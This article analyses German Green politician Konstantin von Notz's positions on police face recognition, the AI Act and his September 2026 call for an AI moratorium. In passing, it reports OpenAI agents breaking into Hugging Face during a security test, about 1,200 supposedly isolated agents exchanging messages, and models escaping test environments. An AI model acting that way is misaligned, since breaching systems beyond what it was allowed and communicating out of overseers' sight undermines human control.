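Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at the federal university for public administration, was more worried about automated data analysis. He called it probably the most powerful instrument the legislature had had to decide on in 25 years. The Greens are more open to it than to face matching. In their motion, they say it can be very valuable in large investigations, provided that the software handles only data that a human officer could also use in that case.

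No remarks by von Notz at the hearing have turned up. At that stage the bills were still in committee, without a final vote.

### Live recognition at stations

Reform of the law on the Federal Police, which guards stations, airports and borders, moved faster. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt of the CSU wants live biometric recognition at stations, similar to what Seehofer shelved in 2020. In his speech *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026), he argued that the police should work with modern technology, not "the tools of yesterday". In the Bundestag's interior committee, the CDU/CSU and SPD supported the bill, the Greens and Die Linke opposed it, and the AfD abstained. The Bundestag passed it on 10 July 2026 (SPD-Fraktion, *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub*, 2026).

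Under the AI Act, the Federal Police may match faces live only if a German statute makes use of the Act's exceptions.

No personal statement by von Notz on the station plans has turned up, but he signed two Green motions in the week of the vote. In one, *Entschließungsantrag*, Mihalic, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) agreed that the 1994 police law came from another time. The other, on police work, demands that no AI-based biometric identification take place in publicly accessible spaces, whether live or retrospective. It covers recordings and drops the word "anlasslos", which settles what the 2020 motion had left open. It makes no exception for an abducted child. The Greens would only let researchers examine whether software that detects patterns, such as a fight or a panic in a crowd, justifies the intrusion. Such software need not identify anyone.

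### Asylum seekers and the intelligence services

The second security package also changes how the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees may match asylum seekers' faces against images on the internet. The government argues that the office has to establish their identity and nationality. Von Notz and colleagues reply that no crime is involved, that asylum seekers depend on the authorities and can hardly object, and that the office would learn far more about them than it needs. They want to abolish the power.

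This is a clear change from 2024. The motion describes the new rules as amendments to an existing Section 15b of the Asylum Act, which the weapons and asylum bill of October 2024 most likely introduced. Von Notz voted for that bill. In his speech that day, he defended its hardship rules for asylum seekers but did not mention face matching by the migration office.

The planned reform of intelligence law is to include AI powers. No statement by von Notz on those powers has turned up, though he sits on the panel that oversees the intelligence services. The Green motion of July 2026 asks the government to defend in Brussels the AI Act's rules for security authorities, but those rules do not apply to the services' own systems because of the national security exemption.

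### The act that implements the AI Act

An EU regulation applies without a national law, but each member state has to decide who enforces it. The Bundestag was due to debate and vote on the government's implementing bill on 11 June 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The Bundestag evidently passed it, because Hamburg (2026) lists it as an adopted act and as the first item on the Bundesrat's agenda for 10 July.

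The government had planned to make the Bundesnetzagentur the main supervisor. For police, migration and border uses, the AI Act requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or an equally independent body. In the search for the jeweller's robber, that supervisor would have to check whether the police are using a banned database. Von Notz and colleagues want specific inspection rights for the supervisors of such searches, but they call for them in the motion on police work, not in connection with this act. How the Greens voted on the act is unclear, and no comment by von Notz was found.

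## The 2026 call for a moratorium and international rules

In September 2026 von Notz turned from police software to AI in general. He and Jörn Pohl, the head of his office, called for a moratorium on new AI applications in a guest article for the news portal T-Online. *Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen*, a report by the news agency dts published in Unternehmen-Heute on 14 September, summarises the article and quotes it at length. Von Notz's earlier statements on AI were mostly about civil liberties, whereas the guest article is about the survival of humanity. He and Pohl wrote it in their own names, so it does not commit the Green group.

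### The warnings behind the article

The weekend before, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US company Anthropic, had asked AI companies to raise their models' capabilities more slowly. He also wanted independent evaluators to work inside the companies, according to 凤凰网's *德国数字部：停止AI发展对欧洲不可行 有效监管需中美参与* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. B.T.'s *Tyskland tror ikke på begrænsning af kunstig intelligens* (2026) adds that two Anthropic employees had warned of a threat to humanity. Evan Hubinger, one of the company's senior safety researchers, that month gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of extinction within a decade, while judging current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026).

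*#Verantwortungslücke 6* (Zehnder, 2026) describes Amodei's proposal as a coordinated slowdown and a temporary moratorium on training the next generation of models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed it, which Zehnder found astonishing because the three don't really like each other.

Several security incidents had made such warnings harder to dismiss. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages. Von Notz and Pohl probably had cases like this in mind when they complained that every few months the public learns from yet another company report how narrowly it has escaped a "real catastrophe".

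### The argument

Von Notz and Pohl call the situation "very serious" and write that humanity is very close to the point of no return but has not reached it. They write that political action has never been more "alternativlos" ("without alternative") than now, borrowing a word that former chancellor Angela Merkel was known for using to describe her policies.

They argue that states left the digital world largely unregulated for two decades. As a result, they say, formerly democratic states around the world became unstable, and power shifted on a massive scale from the state to private companies. In their view, politicians and societies let this happen out of "frightening naivety". They conclude that the survival of humanity must not depend on the "goodwill and moods of a handful of tech oligarchs", and that lawmakers have a duty to create international rules.

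The history is the weakest part of the argument. Social media may well have damaged democracies, but so have economic crises and wars, and the quoted passages offer no evidence to separate their effects. The description also fits the United States better than Europe, where the EU has passed laws on data protection, online platforms and AI. Von Notz had praised the AI Act as a pioneering framework eleven months earlier.

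But if AI could wipe out humanity, a few companies should not decide alone how much of that risk everyone else has to bear, whatever social networks did to elections. The argument depends far more on whether the danger is real and near. Hubinger's estimate supports the call on the size of the risk but less on its timing, because he considers today's models low-risk.

It is also somewhat odd to take a warning from people one calls oligarchs. Lagozinski (2026) reports in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz* that experts suspected motives other than altruism behind the companies' call. A pause can benefit a company that is already ahead, for example by keeping smaller rivals from catching up. Von Notz and Pohl are less open to this suspicion than Amodei because they want states to set the rules and an outside body to monitor them. Such rules could be worth having even if the companies asked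 for them out of self-interest.

### The demands

The moratorium has made the headlines, but von Notz and Pohl word it more cautiously than their other points. They write that, because time is pressing, it can "probably hardly" be avoided any longer. They are firmer about the need for international agreements. The passages that dts quotes leave many details open, though the full article may settle some of them.

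| Demand | What von Notz and Pohl specify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | It should apply to new AI applications | Which applications, for how long, and who enforces it |
| International minimum rules | New agreements, as fast as possible | What the rules would require or forbid |
| A monitoring body | It should check that everyone keeps the rules | Whether it could inspect companies or punish states |
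| Coordination by the UN | They see no other body that could do it at present | How to win over the US and China |
| Supervision of AI laboratories | It should be better than before | Whether national authorities or the new body would do it |
| Public debate | It should deal with the possible consequences of AI | Who would organise it, and how it would affect the law |

The length of the halt matters because the other demands would take time to meet. Presumably, it would last until the minimum rules are in force. The EU needed more than three years to turn the Commission's proposal for the AI Act into law, although its members already share a parliament and a court. A treaty that includes the US and China could take much longer, if it came about at all. Companies and voters would accept a six-month halt more readily than one without an end date. Even the temporary ban on face recognition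 that the Commission once considered had a defined subject and a time limit.

### Applications or models?

An application, such as a chatbot, runs on a model that a company has already trained, and one model can serve thousands of applications. Amodei wanted to pause the training of new models, but in the quoted passages von Notz and Pohl mention only applications.

Taken literally, their moratorium would miss much of the danger they describe, because a laboratory could keep training and testing stronger models during a halt on applications. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while working for a customer. The moratorium would also stop a hospital from buying a new program that looks for tumours in X-rays, although such programs are not thought to threaten humanity.

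The authors more likely meant powerful new AI systems in general, including the models. They write that politicians must get the genie back into the bottle, or at least ensure it does not escape by accident again. This image and their demand for closer supervision of AI laboratories both fit the development of powerful systems better than the release of ordinary apps. The phrase "new AI applications" is clear enough for a newspaper, but a law would have to define it, and the definition would decide whether the halt affects a handful of companies or nearly every software firm in Europe.

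A broad halt would also reverse the approach of the AI Act, which allows whatever it does not ban, by making everything new illegal until someone permitted it. The Act leaves Germany little room to impose such a halt alone. It would require a new EU law, and even that would not apply to AI training in California.

### What the Commission can already do

The European Commission can already stop an individual model. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, six weeks before the T-Online article.

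Suppose a US company releases a model in Europe that turns out to be very good at breaking into hospital networks. The Act's panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission. Under Article 92, the Commission can then evaluate the model and demand access to it, including the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the company to reduce the danger, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

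This procedure is much narrower than a moratorium. The Commission has to examine one model at a time and needs evidence of a serious risk, and that evidence may emerge only after the damage is done. A moratorium would put the burden on the company before release. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model comes onto the market (Article 2(8)), so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run or intervene in a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

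The demand for better supervision of laboratories therefore addresses a real gap. It is also easier to defend than the moratorium, because regulators could inspect a laboratory without stopping a hospital from buying software. The quoted passages do not mention the AI Act, although von Notz and Pohl could have asked the EU to extend the Commission's existing powers to models that companies are still training.

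### The government's position

On the day of the dts report, the federal government rejected a slowdown. A spokesman for the digital ministry, responding to the US companies rather than to von Notz, said it was not a viable path for Europe because the government wanted to strengthen digital sovereignty and therefore advance AI development. Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* carried the statement more than an hour before the report on von Notz.

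The two sides agree on some points. The spokesman took the developers' warnings "very seriously" and spoke of a "completely new threat scenario" if models break out of test environments and enter other systems on their own. He pointed to Germany's new AI safety institute, which had started work, and said Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger of the CDU had recently called for global oversight of AI. The ministry also said effective rules would need the US and China, as 凤凰网 reports, and that Berlin was raising the matter in the G7.

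China is not a member of the G7, so the UN is the more logical choice on this point, though UN membership does not guarantee a government's agreement. US President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" that same day, the Associated Press reported in "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'..." (September 2026). As long as that was the American position, the international part of the proposal had little chance, and the moratorium would have been limited to Europe.

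The objection about competition is strongest against a halt that only Europeans observe. Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in the digital ministry, warned a day later that Europe concentrates too much on regulation and is losing touch with the US and China, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026). A Europe-only halt would do little for safety if the most dangerous models come from elsewhere, and it would make Europe more dependent on the companies that von Notz and Pohl distrust. The objection is much weaker against a halt that binds everyone, since nobody would pull ahead. Von Notz and Pohl want international rules, but they justify the moratorium by the lack of time, which suggests that they would not wait for other countries. The quoted passages do not resolve this problem.

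Wildberger maintained his position in the autumn. At the government's Digital Summit in November, he assigned people who point to the risks of AI to a "Team No" and invited everyone to join his "Team Yes", as Menhard (2026) reports with some irritation in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*. Two weeks later he said Europe had to catch up with the US and China (Euronews, *Wildberger*, 2026).

Von Notz and Pohl's views had more support abroad. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen broke with Trump over the warnings on 16 September, which Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) presents as support for a slower pace. The following week, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of especially powerful AI systems. *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reports that critics warned of a sham solution. The leaders' call is close to what von Notz and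 Pohl want from the UN, but it does not include a moratorium.

### The Green party's own answer

Less than three months after the article, the Greens debated AI at their party conference in Berlin. *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen* (2026) reports that they wanted to shape European AI development rather than "stand on the brake", and its headline describes the state as a major customer for AI. According to Schulze's *Grünen-Parteitag debattiert über KI* (2026), the party wants the EU to put 100 billion euros into AI infrastructure, and critics failed to win stricter ecological conditions.

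The November draft of the leading motion raises some of the same fears as von Notz and Pohl. It refers to AI agents that hack company systems and government portals. It also asks whether AI could at worst wipe out humanity, and answers, "We do not know." The draft warns against leaving control to technology companies or authoritarian governments. Its principles include democratic control of AI and responsibility for those who develop, sell or use it, but they do not include a halt.

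Von Notz and Pohl blame two decades of missing regulation, whereas the draft says that Europe had good reasons to treat digital change as a matter of regulation but invested "dramatically too little" in its own technology. The draft therefore proposes a different remedy: at least 100 billion euros from the next long-term EU budget for AI and the technologies it needs, public authorities as dependable first customers for European suppliers, and more data centres.

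Most of the resistance in the amendments concerned electricity, land and water. Marxen (2026), in *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03*, wanted to delete the call for more data centres and give households priority for water and energy. Schachenmayr, in *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03*, proposed a limit of 25 megawatts for each new data centre and a complete stop to those that run on fossil fuels. Both were still collecting the 91 supporters they needed when they published these texts. In the debate, younger speakers tended to stress the risks of AI, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen* (2026).

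Whether the party's plan contradicts the moratorium again depends on what "applications" means. Europe could pause the most powerful new models and still build data centres, train smaller models and buy software from European companies. A halt on all new applications would hurt those companies, because the state could hardly become their first customer if they were not allowed to sell it anything new. It is unclear whether von Notz spoke or tabled anything at the conference, or whether he has raised the moratorium again since September.
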